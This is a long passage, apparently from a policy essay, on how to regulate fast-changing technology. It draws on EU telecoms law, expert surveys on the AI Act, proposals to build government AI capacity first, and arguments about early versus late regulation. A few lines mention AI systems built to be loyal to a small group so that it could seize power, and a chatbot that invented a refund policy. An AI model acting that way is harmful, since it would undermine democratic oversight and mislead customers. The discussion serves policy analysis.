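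On this account, the roaming rules corrected a fault in the original design, which had assigned a cross-border problem to national regulators. But Cave and colleagues aren't enthusiastic about the result. When they wrote, two years after the charges ended, nobody had measured the effects.

The change to termination rates looks even less like a broken commitment. Only one operator can connect a call to a given customer, so every operator is dominant over calls to its own customers. Every country that completed the analysis of mobile termination found a problem, and a single EU rate meant regulators didn't have to repeat an analysis whose result they could predict. Net neutrality is the best example of a broken commitment, because the legislature banned conduct that its own method would have allowed in a competitive market.

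Legislators also had a practical reason to prioritise fast networks. Cave and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2011–12 these networks covered 82 per cent of American households but only 54 per cent of European ones. They think the EU's approach was better at getting value out of existing networks than at encouraging companies to build new ones. So one of the framework's weaker results came where regulators had largely kept to its original method.

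CERRE's *Ideas for the Future of European Telecommunications Regulations* (2024) credits the framework with accommodating changes in political objectives as well as in technology. Ibáñez Colomo treats many of the same changes as signs that commitment was fading. Both readings fit the record, so the record is weaker evidence that commitment matters than it first appears.

### What the Digital Networks Act would change

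In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2018 code with the *Digital Networks Act* (2026), which would bring much of EU telecoms law into one regulation that applies directly in every country. According to De Luca's *Digital networks act legislation* (2026), the main reason for choosing a regulation is uniform application. The 2018 code was a directive, which countries had to turn into national law by December 2020. The last of them finished in 2024, and technology had little to do with the delay.

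The proposal would keep the three-criteria test, the search for dominant companies and the reviews every five years. It describes the system for regulating dominant companies, in place since 2002, as "well-functioning".

Regulators would have less freedom in choosing remedies, though. They would begin with transparency and equal treatment, then consider access to ducts and poles, and then a standard set of access products. They could impose other kinds of access only after showing that these measures didn't solve the problem. The Commission would no longer have to publish a list of markets. Regulators would also lose the power, which they hadn't used, to make a company separate its network from its other business.

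The proposal breaks more sharply with the 2002 framework on copper. The 2002 framework left the choice of technology to the market. Under the proposal, governments would have to order the switch-off of any remaining copper networks by the end of 2035, except where fibre would be uneconomic and nothing else could replace copper. They would have to act earlier in areas where fibre passes at least 95 per cent of premises and affordable services are available. The proposal describes fibre to the home as "the most future-proof means" of providing fixed connections. That is probably true, but if a better technology appears before 2035, governments will have spent years planning a move to the wrong one.

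The large operators wanted more change. Their trade body, Connect Europe, complained that the draft continued the status quo apart from its rules on radio spectrum, as Mann (2026) reported in *Europe’s telcos*. When Alexandre de Streel, CERRE's academic director, addressed the European Parliament in June, he urged caution about giving the Commission more central powers, since it increasingly pursues industrial policy of its own (*How to improve the Digital Networks Act Proposal*, 2026). He also wanted a clear test that would limit regulation to lasting local bottlenecks.

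The text may still change a good deal. The EU institutions have promised to finish negotiating by the end of 2027, according to *Europe's Digital Networks Act* (de Streel, 2026).

### What a panel of AI experts thought

For AI, the evidence on institutional capacity is mostly opinion. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, surveyed European specialists in 2024 and published the results in *Governing rapid technological change*. It used a Policy Delphi, which is meant to bring out experts' disagreements about what governments should do, whereas an ordinary Delphi survey uses several rounds of anonymous questions to bring experts towards agreement.

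The researchers invited 203 people, of whom 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. In the second round, 18 participants rated the importance of six things for keeping the AI Act future-proof, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers added up each item's ratings, so the highest possible score was 90.

| What the experts rated | Total score | Average rating |
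|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for enforcement | 80 | 4.4 |
| Updating the Act through delegated and implementing acts | 71 | 3.9 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 65 | 3.6 |
| The risk-based approach | 65 | 3.6 |
| Setting standards with industry | 64 | 3.6 |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 61 | 3.4 |

Twelve of the 18 respondents gave enforcement resources the top rating. "Regulation will not solve anything on its own," one wrote, and called for competent authorities that could enforce the law and give advice. The researchers, citing Ibáñez Colomo, conclude that an AI law's durability depends more on political commitment and resources than on its technical details.

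The scores support only part of that conclusion. None of the six items was about whether later legislatures would keep to the Act's principles, so the ratings can't show how much the panel valued legislative commitment. In their comments, some respondents criticised weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law, but that is a complaint about the Commission and other enforcers, not legislatures. The second-highest-rated item, updating the Act through secondary rules, depends on the Act's text as well as on institutions, because the Commission can do it only where the legislature has given it the power.

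The panel was also so small that two people could have closed the gap between the neutral definition and sandboxes by each changing one rating by two points. Enforcement resources have a more solid lead, with an average rating half a point above the runner-up. But respondents rated each item separately, so nobody had to choose between a larger enforcement office and a better definition.

Only one person from industry answered the second round, compared with seven from think tanks and campaign groups, six academics and five policymakers. The researchers doubt that this affected the finding about enforcement, because companies want legal certainty too. That seems reasonable, though a company might want certainty without wanting more inspectors. The larger limitation is that the panel was making predictions, since the first round closed in May 2024, before the Act became law, and nobody had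 enforced it by the second round.

In the first round, 81 per cent of the same panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, and the rest were neutral. Only about a third expected the Act's risk-based approach to prove future-proof. These views are compatible with the high score for enforcement resources, since an office with more staff could fall behind more slowly. Together, the answers suggest that many of the experts thought capacity was necessary but not enough.

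### Is telecoms a fair comparison?

Telecoms changed enormously after 2002, but much of the change was slow because companies had to dig up streets. Under the Commission's proposal, the last copper networks covered by the switch-off could stay in service until about the end of 2039. A review every five years suits an industry like that. But if the length of job that AI agents can handle doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold between reviews.

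Telecoms companies were also unusually easy to regulate, because a former monopoly can't move its cables abroad. But an AI developer can serve customers from another continent, and once it has released a model for download, nobody can recall every copy.

Defenders of institutions could reply that fast change makes them more important, because a fixed text goes out of date sooner. Regulators also don't have to wait five years to respond. The proposed Digital Networks Act would require them to consider without delay whether changes in a market call for new duties. This is a good answer as long as the regulator can see what has changed. A telecoms regulator can count fibre lines, but an AI regulator may have to test a model to learn what it can do, and a newer model may be released before the tests are finished.

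Even in telecoms, a change in how people used the technology sometimes reversed a rule's side effects. Between 2002 and 2006, a 10 per cent cut in mobile termination rates led to a 5 per cent rise in what mobile customers paid, according to research that Cave and colleagues describe. Many calls to mobiles then came from landlines, so these rates brought in money that mobile companies could use to offer low prices and attract customers. When regulators cut the rates, the companies raised prices.

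Later, most calls to mobiles came from other mobiles, and mobile companies largely paid the fees to one another. Countries that began to regulate the fees at that stage saw no such rise. Equally skilled regulators could therefore take the same action and get different results. The example is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology is a minor influence, though it doesn't refute the institutional view, since a good regulator would have monitored the traffic.

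### When a law's categories fail

A regulator can't apply powers that the law doesn't give it. The telecoms framework left out television content because its drafters assumed that they could separate the signal from the programme. Operators were soon using exclusive channels, which the framework didn't cover, to compete for internet customers. Authorities relied on competition law instead, and in the UK the regulator imposed special pay-TV duties on a new entrant. Ibáñez Colomo argues that these duties cancelled out the entrant's advantage over the former monopoly, the opposite of what the framework was meant to do.

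How much extra enforcement capacity helps depends on how many dangerous AI systems the law's definitions cover. Suppose there are 100 such systems on the market, the definitions cover 50 of them, and an office has the staff to examine 20, so it catches 20. Widening the definitions to cover all 100 would catch no more, because the office is already fully occupied. Paying for another 30 examinations would raise the total to 50, but further hiring would then achieve nothing until the legislature changed the definitions. There may therefore be no general answer to whether institutions or drafting matter more, and a government would do better to find out which is limiting its own law.

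Ibáñez Colomo considers the gaps in the telecoms framework relatively minor, and the legislature eventually closed the one that left out services such as Skype. This happened in 2018, fifteen years after Skype launched, but the delay did limited harm because Skype mostly brought customers lower prices. A gap that long in a law on dangerous AI could do much more harm. The AI Act's assumption that each system has an intended purpose is a more serious flaw than either telecoms gap, because so much of the Act depends on it.

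### When the technology changes the institutions

Maas argues that AI could change the content of international law, how states make and enforce it, and the political support it depends on. His argument questions the institutional view's usual assumption that technology changes and institutions respond. AI could similarly change institutions within a country. For instance, AI agents could flood a public consultation with thousands of plausible submissions, or AI companies could hire away a regulator's few engineers.

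The Demos Helsinki panel was worried about this kind of influence. Twelve of the 22 respondents picked the concentration of power in AI companies when asked to choose up to three of the most prominent risks that AI poses to democratic societies, more than picked any other risk. The same problem arises in Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, because if powerful people choose a technology that makes them richer, they will have more influence over the next choice.

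AI could strengthen institutions too. An office of thirty people might use it to read every incident report that companies file, which the staff could never do by hand. But if the office becomes twice as productive while the companies it supervises become ten times as productive, the office will fall behind them. A government that builds a capable regulator in 2026 therefore can't assume that the regulator will still be capable enough in 2031.

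### What would count against the argument?

Supporters of this argument can credit strong institutions when a law lasts and blame weak ones when it fails. For example, cheap storage made the 180-day rule in the American email law of 1986 obsolete, but Congress also had forty years to amend it. A legislature could have updated almost any obsolete law, so if every such failure counts as institutional, no failed law could be evidence against the argument.

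To test this argument, its supporters need to measure institutions before they know the outcome. The AI Act makes this possible because all 27 EU countries have to apply it. Researchers could record how many technical staff each national authority has per company it supervises before a new kind of system appears, then measure how long each authority takes to find out about the system and stop any harm it does. If the well-staffed authorities did no better than the others, that would count against the claim that capacity matters. Richer countries may have both better regulators and more careful companies, so it would also help to track each authority as its staffing changes.

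Legislative commitment is harder to test because legislatures often change a law after it has stopped working, which makes the change look like the cause of the failure. Researchers would have to take a group of laws and decide in advance what each was for and which of its principles were essential. The claim would be in doubt if laws whose principles survived intact stopped serving their purposes as often as laws whose principles did not, or if legislatures regularly rescued a law by abandoning its founding method, as the EU may have done with roaming.

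To test Acemoglu and Johnson's claim, researchers could compare countries that adopt similar AI at a similar speed but have different labour laws and levels of union membership. If pay and employment changed in much the same way in all of them, the technology would probably be the main cause. Large differences that matched the countries' institutions would support the claim, even if their AI laws were nearly identical.

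## Building government capacity before making rules

If weak institutions often limit what a law can achieve, a government could strengthen them first and write most of the rules later. Winter and Bullock (2026), who work at the Institute for Law & AI, argue for this approach to AI in *Radical Optionality*. Optionality means still having several workable courses of action when more information arrives. To preserve it, they want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the staff, information and legal powers needed to regulate well later.

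### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that companies will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
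- The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

Uncertainty about the technology is a reason not to write detailed rules yet. In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to get ahead of home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. But governments shouldn't leave everything to the market either, because some technologies need oversight. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. Since oversight institutions take years to build, governments have to start building them before the danger is clear.

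Winter and Bullock also reject anticipatory governance, which they take to mean predicting how a technology will develop and regulating it in advance. Guston's version, which aims to build a lasting capacity to respond, is closer to their proposal than they suggest.

The proposal is "radical" because of how much governments would spend. The main cost would fall on taxpayers, and under the proposal governments should accept an almost unlimited amount of it, given what is at stake. Harm to innovation is the only downside the proposal treats as a concern.

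The assumption about timing has become easier to accept since they wrote. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 30 November, in which the prime minister quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. In the letter, the institute warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development.

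### What each measure keeps open

A government can't write good safety rules if only the companies know how their models behave. Winter and Bullock therefore want transparency duties, which make companies publish information, and reporting duties, which make them share more sensitive information with an agency in confidence. Both leave the government free to write stricter rules later, based on evidence, and give officials practice at handling companies' secrets. The burden can be light. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

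Audits would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. A legislature that later wants to make such plans binding will need people who can carry out these audits.

Whistleblower protection preserves the option of stopping a release that is dangerous but legal. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like that without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who raised the alarm might have had little protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to deal with such risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who tell an appropriate agency about "substantial and specific" dangers to the public, even when nobody has broken a law.

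Sharing information keeps a joint response to an emergency possible. British and American officials have already tested models together before release, and secure channels for this kind of cooperation would be hard to set up in the middle of a crisis. Winter and Bullock also propose assuring companies that exchanging certain safety information doesn't violate antitrust law.

An agency that can update a law's definitions can change which developers the law covers without waiting for a new statute. The EU AI Act allows this in part, but agencies can't change its choice to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own duties. Winter and Bullock also recommend if-then commitments to keep rules flexible.

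A duty that depends on what a model can do works only if someone can test the model, so governments that want the option of imposing such duties need evaluations. Winter and Bullock propose that Congress establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of the UK's AI Security Institute, in statute and increase its funding. They also propose subsidies for independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

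Good security at AI companies keeps open the option of holding a dangerous model back. If spies have copied its parameters, delaying the release doesn't stop them from using it. Winter and Bullock recommend detailed voluntary standards, which the government could make a condition of its contracts.

They consider hiring the most important measure, because the others need people to carry them out. They want governments to employ more experts than today's laws require, and suggest an American reserve corps of private-sector specialists whom officials could call on in an emergency.

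They also oppose blocking American states' AI laws before Congress has decided on a federal approach. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress passes few laws, so the ban could have left the country with neither state nor federal rules for years.

### Is almost any cost worth paying?

Winter and Bullock argue that a measure with a 95 per cent chance of wasting money and a 5 per cent chance of "some positive impact" would justify its cost a thousand times over. Britain spends £66 million a year on its AI Security Institute. With a 5 per cent chance of success, a year's spending breaks even if success is worth £1.32 billion (£66 million ÷ 0.05). To justify the cost a thousand times over, success would have to be worth £1.32 trillion. That is possible if the institute prevents a catastrophe, but "some positive impact" could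 also mean a slightly better safety test.

A measure's value depends on how much it changes the outcome, so not every measure is worth a lot, even when the stakes are enormous. Suppose a good transition to transformative AI is worth £100 trillion more than a bad one, and the chance of any transition within ten years is 20 per cent. If a measure raises the chance that the transition goes well by 1 in 100,000, it is worth £100 trillion × 0.2 × 0.00001, or £200 million. A government should pay £66 million for it but not £1 billion. If the measure raises the chance by 1 in 1,000, it is worth £20 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closer for any real measure. Current budgets are so small that there is still a good case for spending several times as much, but not for spending almost without limit.

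The 5 per cent claim also assumes that a failed measure does no harm. If a measure has a 5 per cent chance of doing £2 billion of good and a 5 per cent chance of doing £2 billion of damage, its expected benefit is zero, even before subtracting its cost. Winter and Bullock do warn against counterproductive measures, but they also argue against early rules on the grounds that governments are bad at the kind of prediction needed to recognise such measures in advance.

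Reporting duties could backfire if someone stole the reports. A government file on the weaknesses of the most advanced models would be an obvious target, and government systems aren't always secure. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a recent attack on the British government's Department for Work and Pensions, probably carried out with the help of AI tools. Winter and Bullock stress secure handling for this reason, but getting this right would take time and skilled staff.

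Skilled people may be harder to find than money. When a government hires an engineer from a company's safety team, that team loses an expert. Training is better in this respect because it adds to the supply. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions a course on advanced AI that has reached more than 400 British civil servants.

The money could also be spent on other things. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October, alongside £165 million for defences against biological threats. Better detection of new diseases helps whether they come from a laboratory or from nature, so it would be useful even if AI progress stalled. Britain can afford both at this scale, but a rule that justifies almost any spending doesn't help a minister decide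 where the next £100 million should go.

### What governments had built by December 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. Bullock (2026) puts its funding at ten times that of CAISI, which implies a CAISI budget of roughly £7 million. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers and economists as well as technical specialists.

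The three bodies differ in their powers as well as their size. The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it can demand information and fine companies. The British institute does research and depends on companies' co-operation. On 30 November the prime minister asked AI companies to be transparent and work with the institute, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

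Legislatures have made more progress on information than on staffing. California and New York have passed transparency laws for the most advanced models, and the code of practice under the EU AI Act includes reporting duties. But the United States has not replaced the federal reporting rule it abandoned.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some of the closest scrutiny now comes from outside evaluators who work within AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential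 information and ask for delays.

Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, while METR has the access Anthropic agreed to give it. At the November hearing Byrne, who chairs a parliamentary committee on business and technology, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on the use of AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may be reasonable, since the evidence could include trade secrets or help attackers, but outsiders can't easily tell which ones are.

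Evaluators embedded in AI companies can study unreleased models, which a government might otherwise learn about too late. This doesn't automatically make the government more capable, because the expertise builds up in private organisations. A law could require companies to let evaluators send an unredacted report to a public regulator. The prime minister wants other countries to agree on four principles, one of which is independent checking, possibly by experts inside the companies.

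### Does the strategy suit industry too well?

AI companies have good reasons to like a strategy that postpones expensive rules. Several already support more testing, and some have asked for audits. A critic could argue that preparation gives politicians something to announce while companies carry on as before.

Winter and Bullock don't answer this objection directly in their essay, but they do argue that private companies put their shareholders first and so shouldn't decide alone how to weigh AI's risks. They also argue that a treaty banning advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want stricter rules should support preparation now and keep pushing for more.

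This is a good reply if the two efforts don't compete, but legislators have limited time, and some may feel that a transparency law has dealt with the problem. Industry support is weak evidence that a measure is useless, because companies may want competent regulators too. Bullock suggests that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will prefer a government that can respond in a targeted way.

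### Capacity without duties

A public body that can only ask for co-operation may learn of a danger but be unable to act on it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risk. These include having no statutory powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop dangerous activity. In an exchange that Westminster Brief reproduces, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's testing before release hadn't prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister replied that existing law made some of the images illegal.

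Capacity is also easier to cut without duties set out in law. The American reporting rule disappeared because it depended on an executive order, which a new president could revoke. Winter and Bullock propose writing CAISI into statute, which would make it harder to abolish, though Congress could still withhold funding.

Dependence on companies is another risk. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government press release, announces that both companies will help fund the AI Security Institute's research on making AI act as intended. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised a new state biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is putting in. In September 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* raised a possible conflict of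 interest after the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, took a role with Anthropic.

None of this shows that a company has influenced the institute's findings. In its letter to the prime minister, the institute warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, a message that companies would be unlikely to pay for. But a regulator that needs companies' money as well as their permission has two reasons to avoid a dispute. Legal rights of access and secure public funding would remove much of the problem.

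Duties can also fail when the government lacks the capacity to enforce them. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, a podcast discussion (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), discusses the danger that Europe will regulate AI without the expertise to enforce its rules. The case for building capacity first is therefore strongest for duties that take a lot of skill to enforce, such as adequate safety testing. It is weaker for a duty to report serious incidents, which a small office can start to administer at once.

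### Could governments abuse what they build?

Officials with new powers may use them too soon or for bad purposes. Winter and Bullock accept this risk and want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They point out that most of their measures help governments learn about AI without letting them give orders to companies. They leave out wider emergency powers because of the same risk. They also suggest letting officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

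Their own example shows the limits of political supervision. When they wrote, the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over its position in a contract negotiation. White House oversight does little to protect against abuse by the executive branch itself, so Congress and the courts would have to provide most of the protection.

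Legislators also need access to the bodies they supervise. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained that its request to meet the AI Security Institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The delay may just have been poor scheduling, but it held up evidence the committee said it needed.

### What if preparation takes too long?

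Winter and Bullock expect preparation to take years, but transformative AI could arrive sooner. They acknowledge that preparation might not be enough in that case and governments might need to regulate immediately. They argue that even a rushed response would go better if governments already had trained staff, good information and flexible powers.

That seems right, but the argument about long lead times applies to legislation as well as to hiring. An office may recognise a danger within a week but wait a year for Parliament to give it the power to act. In a letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026), the British AI minister, promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but considering an intervention doesn't give ministers the power to use it. To keep an option open when progress is fast, a legislature may have to grant some of the necessary powers in advance, with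 strict conditions on their use. This would make the strategy less cautious than it first appears and bring back some of the risk of abuse.

### Dean Ball's higher bar

Dean Ball was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Like Winter and Bullock, he takes transformative AI seriously and doesn't want to regulate it before anyone knows what it will be like. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he says he might base a personal decision on a guess about AI, but needs much more confidence before recommending a policy with real costs. He argues that regulation tends to lock in the assumptions behind it, which are especially likely to be wrong about AI.

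Ball applied this standard to two California bills. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because he wasn't confident enough about when or how models would become dangerous. He said models couldn't yet reflect well on a problem, catch their own mistakes and try another approach, and he publicly promised to change his position if they learned to. OpenAI then released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. After using it for a few weeks, Ball decided that this was the breakthrough he had described, and a year later he supported SB 53.

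Ball in effect set himself a signpost and a trigger. Winter and Bullock give governments no comparable test for when to stop preparing and start regulating, and Bullock admits that people may disagree about when that time has come. An agency could improve on their proposal by publishing in advance which findings would lead it to ask for stronger powers.

In the meantime, Ball favours "no regrets" policies, which are useful whether or not transformative AI arrives. Many of Winter and Bullock's measures would qualify. But Winter and Bullock would also spend large sums on preparations that might prove useless, while Ball says governments generally shouldn't plan around the effects of breakthroughs that haven't happened. The name "no regrets" is also slightly misleading, because a government can regret what it left out, as with the option of adding no new rule in the earlier regret table.

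Ball's approach also depends on the warning sign appearing early enough. In 2025, he thought transformative AI still needed the ability to pursue goals over long periods and to keep learning from experience. He guessed it would arrive between 2029 and 2035, with a lot of uncertainty either way. Agents have since become much better at long tasks. Ball also expected the politics of AI to become coarser and more populist, so legislators who wait until they understand the technology better may find it harder to pass a sensible law.

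## Waiting for evidence, or acting while change is still cheap

Dean Ball changed his mind about regulating AI after seeing what a new model could do. Some critics of early regulation want stronger evidence than that and would wait for harms that existing law can't deal with. Their opponents think a law passed then may come too late to change much.

### The case for permissionless innovation

Permissionless innovation means letting people develop and sell a new technology without first getting government permission. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he compares the legal default to a traffic light. On green, developers go ahead unless a law stops them, and on red they wait for permission. Thierer wants the default close to green.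 According to a summary in R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and use targeted laws against specific abuses.

People who share this view worry most about wrong guesses that become permanent. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that companies reorganise around a new statute, and that people who make a living from compliance then have a reason to defend it. A large state's mistakes can also spread to other states. California's fire-safety rule for furniture fabric became, in effect, a national standard, and people learned only later that the flame retardants used to meet it harmed people's health.

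Repealing a rule may not undo its effects either. An engineer who blogs as prof serious argues in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026) that a rule can shape the design of a young technology, and that the design may be harder to change than the rule. For example, if a law required a person to approve each payment an AI agent makes, banks and shops would build their systems around approval screens. They might keep those screens for years after the law was repealed.

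Early rules can also protect established companies. Chisholm's *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* gives the example of American drone rules, which require operators to keep a drone in sight unless they get a waiver. Amazon and Alphabet can more easily afford to seek approval than a start-up can. The harm from this kind of caution is also hard to see. A regulator that approves a deadly drug faces hearings and headlines, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a good drug it delayed.

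In the meantime, existing law can deal with many harms. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent because its chatbot had invented a refund policy. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Chisholm accepts that lawmakers may sometimes need a rule before anyone gets hurt, but only if they can point to a specific danger that existing law doesn't cover, and keep the rule narrow. A duty to test whether models can help with biological weapons could probably meet those conditions, since lawsuits would normally come only after an attack.

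### The Audio Home Recording Act

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 looks like a law passed too early, because the personal computer soon made it obsolete. In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape (DAT), which, unlike ordinary cassettes, let people make copies of copies without losing sound quality. Record companies feared that one purchased album could supply thousands of listeners.

Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) describes the compromise Congress adopted. Manufacturers had to build in a system that let people copy an original recording but not the copy. They also paid a 2 per cent levy on each digital recorder, and the money went to record companies, music publishers, songwriters and performers. In return, consumers could copy music for their own use without fear of a lawsuit.

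The government estimated that the royalties would total $188 million in the first two years, according to Bambauer's *Everything You Want* (2024). But few people wanted digital audio tape (DAT) machines. In 2012 the fund paid $5.5 million to 200,000 claimants, an average of $27.50 each.

Listeners had started copying music on computers, but the Act covered only devices whose primary purpose was to record music. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that it didn't cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player that copied its files from a computer. The trial judge had concluded that exempting computers would let any device escape the Act by passing music through a hard drive. Judge O’Scannlain replied in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999) that this might be true, but that the Act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole".

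Congress clearly backed the wrong technology, but it's less clear that waiting would have helped. Authors Alliance argues that any technologist could have told Congress in 1992 that digital music wouldn't stay on special music recorders. On that view, Congress needed better advice more than extra time. Bambauer offers a political explanation, which is that the computer industry was already strong enough to keep its products out of the law and gave its consent in exchange for the exemption. By 1997 the industry would have been even stronger, so a later law might well have had the same gap.

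The Act has been hard to get rid of. In March 2020 the royalty judges were still deciding who should get the record companies' and performers' share of fees from 2007 to 2011 (Justia, *Copyright Royalty Board, Library of Congress March 2020*, 2020). But it may not have done much damage, since Rosenblatt and Singer (2026) judge in *How Long Does It Take for Copyright Law to Catch Up* that it had virtually no impact on the music industry.

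It didn't do much for established companies either. Record companies were entitled to about 38 per cent of the fund and music publishers to 17 per cent, but the fund was tiny. Bambauer compared the Act with two other American laws, on computer chips and boat hulls, that industries had largely designed for themselves, and found that all three had fallen into disuse. He concluded that such laws are less dangerous than critics fear. But three cases are weak evidence, and companies would find it much harder to ignore an AI licence than a levy on tape recorders.

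Much of the delay to DAT came before the Act, while record companies threatened to sue, lobbied for import bans and refused to release albums on the new tapes. The Act ended that dispute by protecting manufacturers who complied. Unsettled law can harm a technology just as bad law can, and people who favour waiting should take that into account.

They should also allow for how long the law may take to respond. Rosenblatt and Singer measured how long American copyright law took to settle the rules for six ways of distributing music. Radio took 71 years, home taping took 18, and websites that host users' uploads, the quickest of the six, took eight. These figures run to the last important legal change, so some people may have got a remedy sooner. Even so, eight years is about twice the time between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2026.

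The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Dickinson uses as a case study, is better evidence for the danger of early laws. Congress passed it in 1986 to target hackers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. As computers spread, an employee who checked private email at work, against company policy, could arguably be breaking a federal anti-hacking law. The Supreme Court didn't reject that reading until 2021. The law put ordinary people at risk of prosecution for decades, as critics of early legislation would expect. But lower courts disagreed about its meaning throughout that time, which also counts against leaving new technology to the courts.

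### The case for acting early

Under the precautionary principle, governments shouldn't wait for certainty before preventing a serious danger. Governments agreed to a mild version for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that version, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention.

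Stricter versions of the precautionary principle make developers prove that a technology is safe before they sell it. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer objects to this as the "mother, may I" approach. Stricter versions are also hard to apply consistently, because delaying AI has its own dangers, such as deaths from diseases that AI could have helped to cure. The mild version avoids most of this problem because it lets governments weigh the drawbacks of prevention.

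For AI, the argument depends largely on how quickly the technology settles. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year while algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together, they give growth of 12 to 15 times a year. At the lower rate, the total would grow more than 1,700-fold in the three years the EU took to pass the AI Act. These figures measure the inputs to AI, and harm need not grow as fast, but a government that waits for one legislative cycle may then face a very different technology.

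Power could also become entrenched early. Large technology companies have already threatened to withdraw services from whole regions during disputes over regulation. Such threats would be much stronger if hospitals, banks and ministries ran on one company's models. The Centre for Future Generations also worries about power within governments. People who want to seize power normally need many others to obey them, some of whom may refuse. A small group with capable AI systems built to be loyal to it might not need other people's cooperation.

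Dependence can also build up without anyone planning it, and this can create the Collingridge dilemma even within a single office. Suppose a benefits office replaces most of its caseworkers with AI agents that turn out to treat some claimants unfairly. If the office discovers this in the first year, it can switch the agents off and call the caseworkers back. Five years later, the caseworkers have other jobs, nobody remembers the old procedures, and switching off the agents would stop everyone's payments.

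The Centre for Future Generations bases its warning on scenarios that illustrate how the chance to act might be lost, but not how soon. It also concedes that the AI Act could be premature and lock institutions into the wrong approach.

Governments have sometimes managed to change an industry very late. American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the government finished phasing it out for cars in 1996. The oil companies' power did not last, but nobody could repair the harm to children who had already breathed in the lead.

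### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analyzed choices that can't be undone. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley to make a reservoir. If it leaves the valley alone, it can still build the reservoir after learning more about what each is worth, but once it floods the valley, it can't go back. Leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra value, which officials miss if they treat the decision as now or never. This extra value exists only if they might learn something while waiting that would change their minds.

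Arrow and Fisher were writing about preserving nature, so their argument supported caution about developing natural areas. With AI, people who want to regulate now and people who want to wait for evidence can both use it, because harms and laws can both be hard to undo.

Suppose a new kind of AI has a 20 per cent chance of doing serious harm, which would cause a loss of 100. If the government makes a rule now, it will cost 10 and prevent the whole loss. If the government never made a rule, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 100, or 20, so acting now is better than doing nothing.

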